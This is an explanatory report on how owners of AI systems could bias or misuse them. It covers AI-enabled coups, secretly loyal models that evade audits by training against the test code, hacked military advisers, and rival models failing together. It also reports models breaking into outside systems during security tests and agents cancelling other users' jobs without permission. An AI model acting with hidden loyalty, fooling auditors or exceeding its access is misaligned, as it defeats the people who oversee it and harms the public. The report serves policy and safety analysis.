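The training stage at which a bias appears doesn't show whether it was deliberate. In post-training, the people who rate answers may reward whatever sounds right to them, which may differ between Hangzhou and California. A developer could also introduce a bias deliberately in pre-training, by choosing which text to keep. Researchers can detect a bias from a model's answers and find where it enters by changing one stage at a time, but to learn whether anyone intended it, they need instructions, laws or testimony from staff.

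There is such evidence for Grok, because xAI's prompts are written down and Musk publicly announced several of the changes. Finke and Casper cite another case, from February 2025, in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's prompt that excluded sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Chinese law is part of the evidence about Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and distinguishes censorship imposed by a government from bias that models absorb from society. The regulations may explain why, in Guey and colleagues' results, ByteDance's model gave neutral answers 80 per cent of the time on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but only 27 per cent of the time on trade.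 They give companies a strong motive to restrict answers, but don't prove that the law caused any particular one.

Finke and Casper offer three possible explanations for the favouritism reported in *Corporate Loyalty*, but its cause is not yet known. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the favouritism by accident, for example by training on internal documents in which employees speak well of their employer. Or the favouritism may have emerged on its own in models that can identify their developer.

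Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude should be "quite cautious" about causing the company reputational, legal or financial harm, which offers some support for the first explanation. But that passage covers harm from Claude's own actions, such as helping with a crime, not how it should discuss the news. If Claude learned from that passage to defend Anthropic, this would be closer to an accident. OpenAI's guidelines prohibit its models from steering users by leaving out relevant facts, yet its models showed some favouritism too, so a written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

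Developers could answer much of this themselves by running the same 206 stories through their saved copies of the models from each stage of training, with and without the system prompt. If the favouritism appeared only after training on employees' documents, for example, the second explanation would be much more plausible. Finke and Casper have invited the companies to investigate and report their findings.

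A greedy owner has little reason to accept that invitation. An owner who discovers that a model is slightly biased in the company's favor can leave it that way without giving an order that someone could later leak, and outsiders cannot tell whether the owner ever checked. Requiring owners to run such tests and publish the results would remove the excuse of ignorance. Rivals could help enforce the requirement because they have the skill to repeat the tests and a commercial interest in doing so.

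## How could a malicious owner use AI to take power?

Rulers have always needed other people's help. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to obey, officials to falsify the count and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. The AI's owner could then seize a country with few or no supporters.

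A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Officers can stage one with troops, and an elected leader can do it gradually by taking over the courts and the legislature, as in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

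A small force can be enough to seize power. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever seems to have won already. Plotters with a tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new regime. Similarly, a coup could succeed with only 10 per cent of an army's robots serving the plotters if the other robots do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

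### Loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The most obvious is a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys one leader. People could set this up without planning a coup. An army might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. Telling a machine to follow instructions is also easier than telling it what to do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

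An AI system could also be secretly loyal to its owner while appearing to serve the public or the army that bought it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about company leaders doing this. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them helped to design weapons for the army. The army might test the weapons carefully and still find nothing, because the tampering happened years earlier inside the company.

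The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. As models become more dangerous, fewer employees will be allowed to use the unrestricted versions, but a chief executive, and perhaps a president, can insist on having one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI that matched human experts, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. That condition is very uncertain, but even millions of copies would be a larger staff than any government's opposition could hire.

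These dangers add to one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers, for instance, could use them to hide a loyalty that no outside auditor can find.

### Routes for presidents, executives and officers

A head of state has the simplest route to power because it requires no secrecy. Suppose an army rushes to buy autonomous weapons during a dispute with a rival power. The president insists that the weapons obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Critics object, but the president has the authority and the public is worried about war. Once enough of these weapons are in service, the president can ignore a court ruling and use them to clear away protesters, which soldiers might have refused to do. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution but isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its writers did not have robots in mind.

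A leader could go far towards taking power without any robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would let them watch far more people and prosecute opponents for offences they overlook in everyone else. It would also replace officials who might have stalled the work or told a journalist about it.

The head of an AI company has better access to AI but no lawful authority over an army, so they must hide their plan. Davidson and colleagues suggest that they might use secretly loyal military systems, break into an army's systems from outside, or build weapons in automated factories faster than the government can react. The last is the most speculative because it needs an industry that runs almost without workers.

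Military officials command troops and may be among the few people cleared to use the strongest cyber tools. In one hypothetical scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support, as plotters used to do by seizing the radio station.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

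In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all of this would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time. They assume AI better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Some of the scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers.

Hacking and AI research are the areas where AI has come closest, by late 2026, to what a malicious owner would need to take power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August. Progress in AI research is arguably more worrying, because it reduces the number of people who know how a model was trained.

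Persuasion is harder to judge, because although Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was good at steering readers towards sponsored books, a person gives up very little by choosing one book over another. Davidson expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding or mathematics, because nobody can check a political plan as quickly as a computer can check a proof.

Armies still depend on people. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that, according to the military, humans make the final decisions. A malicious owner therefore can't yet take power by replacing soldiers with AI. Surveillance and selective prosecution mostly require a lot of competent office work, which current systems can do. This makes heads of state the more immediate danger, particularly where they already face few checks. Davidson considers countries like China and Russia at very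 high risk because their leaders have, in effect, completed the first half of an executive coup.

### How many people would have to keep quiet?

As long as people do the training, an owner needs accomplices to give an AI a secret loyalty, whereas building an openly loyal army requires no conspiracy. Davidson thinks the best-placed employees are those who carry out the last stages of training, which give a model its personality and goals. Recruiting the team that tests for hidden goals would also help, but the plotters could do without that team if they can read its code, since they could then train the model to pass the tests. Other employees might still discover the change in the training data records or through their own tests.

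The table shows the chance that nobody talks, if each person who knows decides independently. The probabilities of talking are invented.

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance of talking | Each has a 10% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 25 | 60% | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | less than 0.01% |

Plotters would pick people they trust, so their true odds are probably better than this. But the loyalty also has to stay secret. Davidson points out that someone might discover it five years later with a better test, if a copy of the model survives.

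Automation would change a plot's chances more than anything else. If AI systems did all the training and obeyed the chief executive, the number of people who knew about the plot could fall to one. Anthropic's figure for August suggests that people still lead about three quarters of its research, so a plot there would have to get past many people. That protection will shrink if companies automate their research as fast as they expect to.

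### Objections and answers

Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. Davidson's answer depends on who is plotting. A company might have far better AI than anyone else. A president doesn't need better AI, because the government decides what software runs on its robots, and an opponent with an equally good AI has no way to install it there. The answer is more convincing for presidents, because a company would first need a long lead over its rivals, and the leading developers' public models are currently only a few months apart.

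Neither Filan nor Davidson could think of an arms manufacturer that had used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson says this is because the planes needed pilots, whom the air force trained, and because several manufacturers supplied the armed forces and would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need pilots, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with other suppliers.

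Filan's best objection is that a plotter ought to be afraid of the AI. A model that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else could also hide its own aims from the chief executive. Even a plotter who was 95 per cent sure of the model would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of handing the country to a machine, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company releasing a powerful model has already accepted some of this risk, and that teaching the model a loyalty need not add much. He conceded that a plotter would have to get the AI into the army faster than its rivals' systems, which should make a cautious person hesitate but is less likely to deter someone who would attempt a coup.

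Davidson himself pointed out that making all of a modern army's AI systems secretly obey one person might be too hard. There would be hundreds of them, controlling different equipment, and contractors would review the designs with foreign spies in mind.

The remedy may also make a country too stable if AI systems enforce the law perfectly. Filan noted that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. Davidson accepted that even a carefully written rule might lock in too much, and suggested that in a crisis an AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. That would settle some cases, but it would do little to help people living under a dictator's laws.

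Leaders could also abuse the warning that AI might be used to seize power, by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies on the grounds that this keeps the other side from doing so. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will support neutral safeguards because none of them knows who will be in a position to take over. That reason is least likely to persuade a leader who already has a good chance of being in that position.

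Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent but called the number "very made up". Davidson reached it by imagining two doubtful steps, such as an executive daring to attempt a coup and the technology working, and giving each a chance of about 40 per cent. The chance of both is then 16 per cent, before allowing for anything else that could stop a coup. Davidson then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a president and a company are separate threats. The estimate is best read as a rough judgment that a coup is unlikely but not remote.

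### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides what the military may do with an AI system. They disagreed about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that matter most in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, though nobody was attempting a coup.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Pentagon), told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

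The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from defence work as a possible source of spying or sabotage. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adds that President Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

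The government argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on a military. It also feared sabotage. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. This is similar to the fear of a secret loyalty, with the company as the malicious owner.

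Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Anthropic's lawyer said that if the model didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could just not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The company also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

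The government had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it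 would probably agree to rehear the case.

Both sides have a point. If a company can rewrite a model after an army has come to depend on it, the company has power that voters never gave it. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Davidson's doubts about the Constitution suggest that the law on autonomous weapons has gaps. The government also went further than it needed to if it only wanted to protect its own systems.

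The dispute weakens a proposal in Davidson and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes contracts between companies and governments as a particularly promising check because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic kept its terms, but the government dropped it and remains free to buy from a competitor with looser terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities.

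### Safeguards inside a developer

Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules requiring their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get round the company's security or give a model a secret loyalty. Some developers have published such rules. Anthropic's rules require Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But an owner who controls the training can make a version without the rules, and companies have long kept models with few safeguards for use in internal research. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies require several people's permission to use such a model and record its use, or avoid making such models at all.

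Audits are meant to catch a model that only pretends to follow the rules. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) found that questioning a model from outside mostly missed a secret loyalty, while inspecting its training data caught it. Auditors therefore need access inside the company. The White House accord's auditors and Anthropic's embedded evaluators might have it, but neither arrangement necessarily includes a search for secret loyalties. The accord's auditors also report to the company's own board, which offers some protection against a rogue engineer but much less against a founder who controls the board.

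Separation of duties makes tampering harder. Different teams control different stages of training, and more than one person reviews each code change. The company also computes a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that no longer matches if anybody alters the parameters. Davidson would also store a copy of each model securely outside the company, so that a plotter couldn't destroy the evidence before better tests existed. It is hard to say how much of this developers already do. Davidson and Filan both admitted they didn't know exactly how the companies divide the work, and most outsiders know no more.

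Shared access means no single person or group has the strongest capabilities to itself. Davidson and colleagues would make most of them public and give the dangerous ones to several vetted groups, such as auditors and members of the legislature from all major parties. The people who secure important computer systems would get new hacking abilities before anyone else. Developers partly share access by selling most of their models. Withholding the most sensitive ones is reasonable protection against criminals, even though it concentrates power.

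The same conflict arises over proposals to merge American AI development into one government project. A single project would end the race between American developers and could be easier to guard against foreign spies. But no other developer would be skilled enough to check its models, and the army would depend on one supplier. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed project could still be safer than the present arrangement, which places few constraints on anyone, but that several regulated companies would be safer still.

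Staff who report wrongdoing are the last safeguard. Davidson and colleagues call for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Davidson also encourages employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to check for themselves that nobody could secretly build a loyalty into a model. He is much more wary of employees secretly altering a model to prevent a coup, because that is so similar to what someone plotting a coup would do.

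A determined chief executive or president could remove many of these safeguards before trying to seize power. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they already had the means. Even a safeguard that is just slow and contentious to remove would stop some of them. To stop the rest, a safeguard must depend on someone the owner can't dismiss, such as a court or a legislature, and most of the safeguards developers have adopted so far don't.

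## Do rival systems protect people from a malicious one?

A malicious owner can dismiss staff and switch off their own company's safeguards, but has no such power over competitors. The protection competitors offer depends on how many owners would have to behave badly to cause a disaster.

The earlier example had five owners, each with an independent 10 per cent chance (p) of being malicious. If one malicious owner is enough for a disaster, the risk with n owners is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the earlier figure of 41 per cent for five. If a disaster happens only when all n owners are malicious, the risk is pⁿ, or 0.001 per cent for five, which is 10,000 times lower than with a single owner. If a disaster requires at least three of the five to be malicious, the risk is 0.9 per cent.

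These figures assume the owners are independent. Suppose that with probability c a common cause makes all five turn out the same way, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance that all five are malicious is cp + (1 − c)pⁿ, and the chance that at least one is malicious is cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). In this model, c is also the correlation between any two owners.

| Correlation | At least one of five | At least three | All five |
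|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between owners' malice lowers the risk when one malicious owner is enough to cause a disaster, because malicious owners then tend to occur together, which leaves more cases with none. But it greatly weakens the protection that rivals offer when a disaster requires all of them to be malicious. Even a correlation of 0.2 makes that outcome 2,000 times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

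Rival owners could all misuse their AI at the same time if one government controlled them. Their AI systems could also fail together, because developers train on much the same text, use similar methods and buy from the same suppliers. Such a shared failure would matter even if only one owner were malicious, since the others would rely on their own systems to notice an attack and stop it.

### Rivals that fail together

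Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three forecasts removes about 53 per cent of the variance in the error when their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only 15 per cent when the correlation is 0.77, so the second and third models' forecasts add little.

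Part of this correlation comes from the events being forecast rather than from the models. When something surprising happens, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, whether or not they learned from the same text. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly points out that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other.

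*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, only on questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. Some extra agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

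Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms' rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, but if one model underrated an applicant, applying to other firms helped much less than it would have with unrelated rankings.

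Shared suppliers can have the same effect. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems during security tests run by a company called Irregular, which says a single issue caused all four cases (Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google's Gemini got into three companies' servers, apparently because of a badly configured test, and reportedly took no information (Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Competition had not made the four developers independent of one another, and it didn't make the problem public quickly. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper had reported it.

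All this evidence concerns mistakes, and it can't show whether owners share motives. But it limits how far people can rely on rivals to catch a malicious owner. Suppose a hidden flaw in that owner's product has a 20 per cent chance of getting past any one rival's checks. If four rivals' checks are independent, the flaw has a 0.16 per cent chance of getting past all of them (0.2⁴). If the correlation between their checks is 0.5, that chance rises to about 10 per cent.

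### Germs, software and coups

A biological attack is the danger most likely to require only one malicious person. A pathogen can spread by itself, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people. Four decent owners could offer their AI to vaccine researchers, but someone would still have to build a factory to make the vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. That is only one study, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments and suppliers may find it easier to stop an attack while the attacker is still acquiring these than after a release.

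In computer security, defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 per cent.

If a program has 100 flaws, a defender with this system finds 77 and repairs 61, leaving 39. An attacker with an equally good but unrelated system would find about 30 of those (77 per cent of 39). An attacker with the same system would find the same 77 flaws, of which only 16 would still be open. Correlation therefore helps the defender here, but 16 open flaws are still too many when an attacker may need only one, so the defender also has to keep searching and repair quickly.

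*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared AI attackers and defenders in live hacking contests. When the defenders had to keep their services running as well as block intruders, the difference between the two sides' success was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove they were equal, and the researchers do not claim that the result applies everywhere. Hospitals, for instance, are slow to install security fixes, and even an excellent security system from a rival developer can't protect them until they install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that, like hospitals, are late to adopt defences.

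A seizure of power succeeds only if most of the other owners let it happen, which they may do without being malicious. In Davidson's account of coups, plotters with a tenth of an army can win if everyone else believes the matter is settled. Suppose each of four other owners has an independent 30 per cent chance of standing aside, and a coup succeeds if at least three of them do. The coup then has an 8 per cent chance of success. If half the time all four instead follow the same cue, such as a rumour that the coup has already succeeded or an order from the same president, and have a 30 per cent chance of all standing aside together, the coup's chance of success rises to 19 per cent. Five companies that answer to one government may therefore offer little more protection than a single company would.

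### The case for many developers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single AI project. The institute funds the decentralised technologies the essay recommends, but the essay does not claim that many systems would be safer.

Like Bostrom, it warns of a single point of failure. It adds that a single project would attract ruthless people, because whoever reached the top would have so much power. If that is right, a sole owner is more likely to be malicious than any one of five rivals. In the example above, if the sole owner's chance of being malicious rose from 10 per cent to more than 41 per cent, a single project would be more dangerous than five, even where one malicious owner is enough to cause the harm.

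Competitors can also examine one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher calls rough, points out that rivals have both the skill to detect malpractice and a reason to expose it. The designers of a single project could try to replace this scrutiny with audits and rules about sharing access. But a powerful project could later abandon those policies, whereas it couldn't simply choose to have no competitors.

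The essay's other important argument is that rivals have less reason to strike first when several developers are at a similar level. If one project seemed about to gain control over everybody, a nuclear-armed rival might attack to stop it. The developers have to stay at a similar level, though, because the same fear returns each time one of them pulls ahead.

### The case against

More developers mean more places from which someone can steal a dangerous model. If each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 23 per cent. Forethought notes that a single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money for each, but would also attract more determined spies. In this example, the single project would be safer as long as its own risk of theft stayed below 23 per cent.

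Powerful systems or their owners might also fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour several systems over one, but they accept that people could become "civilian casualties" of a long conflict even if many of the systems were on their side.

Rivals might also collude. Five owners who divide power among themselves offer no more protection than one, and their AI systems might cooperate against people without the owners' knowledge. A reader replying to *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that systems of unrelated design are less likely to collude and so would be better at checking one another. Chatham House, a British policy institute, expects a wider choice of suppliers to reduce groupthink in the industry. Both points depend on real differences between the systems, and a new competitor that trains its model on a rival's answers adds little variety.

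Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether the West should have one AI project or several. Its best guess is that merging them would do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. That view seems reasonable if the threat is a coup, but much less so if it is a biological attack.

### If one system in ten is on our side

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend their preference with a thought experiment in which superintelligent systems pursue their own aims and each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many systems, because a minority can form alliances, as small states do.

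How well rival systems protect people depends on how large a minority of them must share humanity's values. With five systems, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single system. But if people need at least two such allies, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and if they need three, it is below 1 per cent. Adding more systems makes the outcome more predictable but not better. With 100 systems, there is a 98 per cent chance of at least five allies, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of at least 20.

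The thought experiment also assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If all the developers used the same alignment methods, those methods would probably work for nearly all the systems or for hardly any. People would then face something like the original 10 per cent gamble, however many systems there were.

Conflict matters more as each system becomes more trustworthy. Suppose that a tenth of the systems share humanity's values, and that this is enough to protect people unless a ruinous war breaks out. Many systems are then safer than one as long as the chance of war is below 90 per cent. If a single system had a 90 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance of war would have to be below 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a single system could be safer if conflict is likely enough, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

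The same reasoning applies to human owners. If nine in ten are decent, a sole owner will probably be decent, and adding more makes sense only if the harm from a malicious minority and from conflict between owners stays small. People who expect most owners to abuse their power have a much stronger reason to want many owners.

The reader who replied to the Foresight essay is more hopeful, arguing that people might be unable to defeat a superintelligent system by themselves but could still decide a fight between two evenly matched ones. They would need to know which system was on their side, and a malicious owner's system would presumably claim that it was.

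### One agent for everyone or one each

Rival systems can also do damage when nobody is malicious. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents had to share a scarce resource.

The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. In the main comparison, the separate agents could message one another.

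The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
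| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the food and travel setting, one user in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent met these requests about twice as often as the separate agents. The separate agents often placed the order before reading the message about the request.

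Larger groups made the agents passive. With the computing budget, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents did something in groups of four, but only 10 per cent in groups of 16. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a high group score could hide bad treatment of some members.

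Better rules removed much of the gap. In the clinic, Opus 5's separate agents rose to 95.3 per cent, above the shared agent's original 84.3, when given rules such as booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives. In the food and travel setting, Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts. When the software made agents read their messages before paying, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without that check. But such rules require someone who can impose them, and rival companies' agents may meet in places where no one can.

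The experiment didn't test a malicious agent or a corrupt owner, so its results show the drawbacks of separate agents but not how much protection they provide. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create competition for scarce resources. They used Claude models to judge whether agents had asked permission, and didn't check those judgments against people's.

As a rough calculation, if a malicious owner of the shared agent would reduce the result to zero, while separate agents would perform as in the table, the shared agent with Opus 5 is still better on average unless the chance of a malicious owner is above 53 per cent for the computing budget, 16 per cent for the clinic and 12 per cent for merging code. A malicious owner could do far more harm than ruining one night's work, which would lower all these thresholds.

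### The dilemma of open-weight models

Releasing an open-weight model protects its users from a greedy or overbearing owner, because the owner can no longer change their copies or cut them off. But it also arms malicious users. For dangers where one attacker is enough, the number of potential attackers now includes everyone who downloads the model.

Suppose a million people use a model. If one in 100 million users would attempt a mass killing with its help and succeed, the chance of at least one mass killing is about 1 per cent. At one in a million, it is 63 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the rate would change with each model, because a more capable one lets less skilled people succeed.

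Releasing a model's weights gives an attacker, such as a would-be bioterrorist, a larger share of what they need than it gives people resisting a coup by a powerful AI owner. The bioterrorist might need only one copy of the model. An owner with a frontier model and enough chips can run millions of copies, and opponents with an older open model and a few machines can't match that.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that developers should open their models earlier because the public finds flaws that a company's own testers miss. This probably works for ordinary faults, but it is less promising for secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger detected the ones in their study by inspecting the training data, which a developer can keep private even when it releases the model's weights.

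Releasing a model openly also creates fewer independent systems than the number of users suggests. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 8 percentage points on the larger of their two leaderboards. If thousands of companies build on one open model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to use that flaw against many of them.

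The case for releasing open models is strongest in computer security, because they trail closed models by about half a year in cyber capabilities. Defenders with access to the better closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws. Half a year is much less useful against a new pathogen, unless governments use it to improve detection and speed up vaccine production.

Developers could therefore decide separately how widely to share each capability. Sharing the most dangerous ones among vetted groups, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would end exclusive control without making them available to the public. Developers could also remove hazardous biology from the training data of models they publish. This would make misuse harder but not impossible, because someone with the right texts and enough skill could train some of that knowledge back in.

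## Do regional differences contain harm or spread it?

Developers in different countries are more independent than those under one government, because no single president can order them all to stand aside. Borders can also keep a bad product away from some of the people it would hurt. But a region needs its own developers, or some power over foreign ones, to get either benefit.

### Where the computing power is

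According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a country can host many chips without having much control over them.

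China is the only other country with developers near the frontier, and it is far behind in hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

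The United States and China both depend on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A war over the island would therefore set back developers everywhere, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies.

Europe, the Gulf and India have developers too, such as Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Sarvam in India, but they work on a much smaller scale. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart of Epoch AI's data by the writer Dror Poleg. All the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment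 (2026).

The Gulf states offer energy and money to attract foreign developers, though Epoch AI warned in April that the war in Iran could disrupt their investments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for fair access to computing power and data in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which suggests that India has too little of both. The balance of computing power may not change much soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which leaves about 69 per cent for the United States.

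Most governments therefore can't restrain a malicious owner by backing a rival of their own, but they can decide what foreign companies may sell to their residents.

### How governments dealt with Grok's images

In late 2025, users of X could have Grok edit photos of real people to make them appear undressed. Many did this to photos of women, and some to photos of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Most of the people pictured were not the ones using the tool, so competition for customers did little to protect them.

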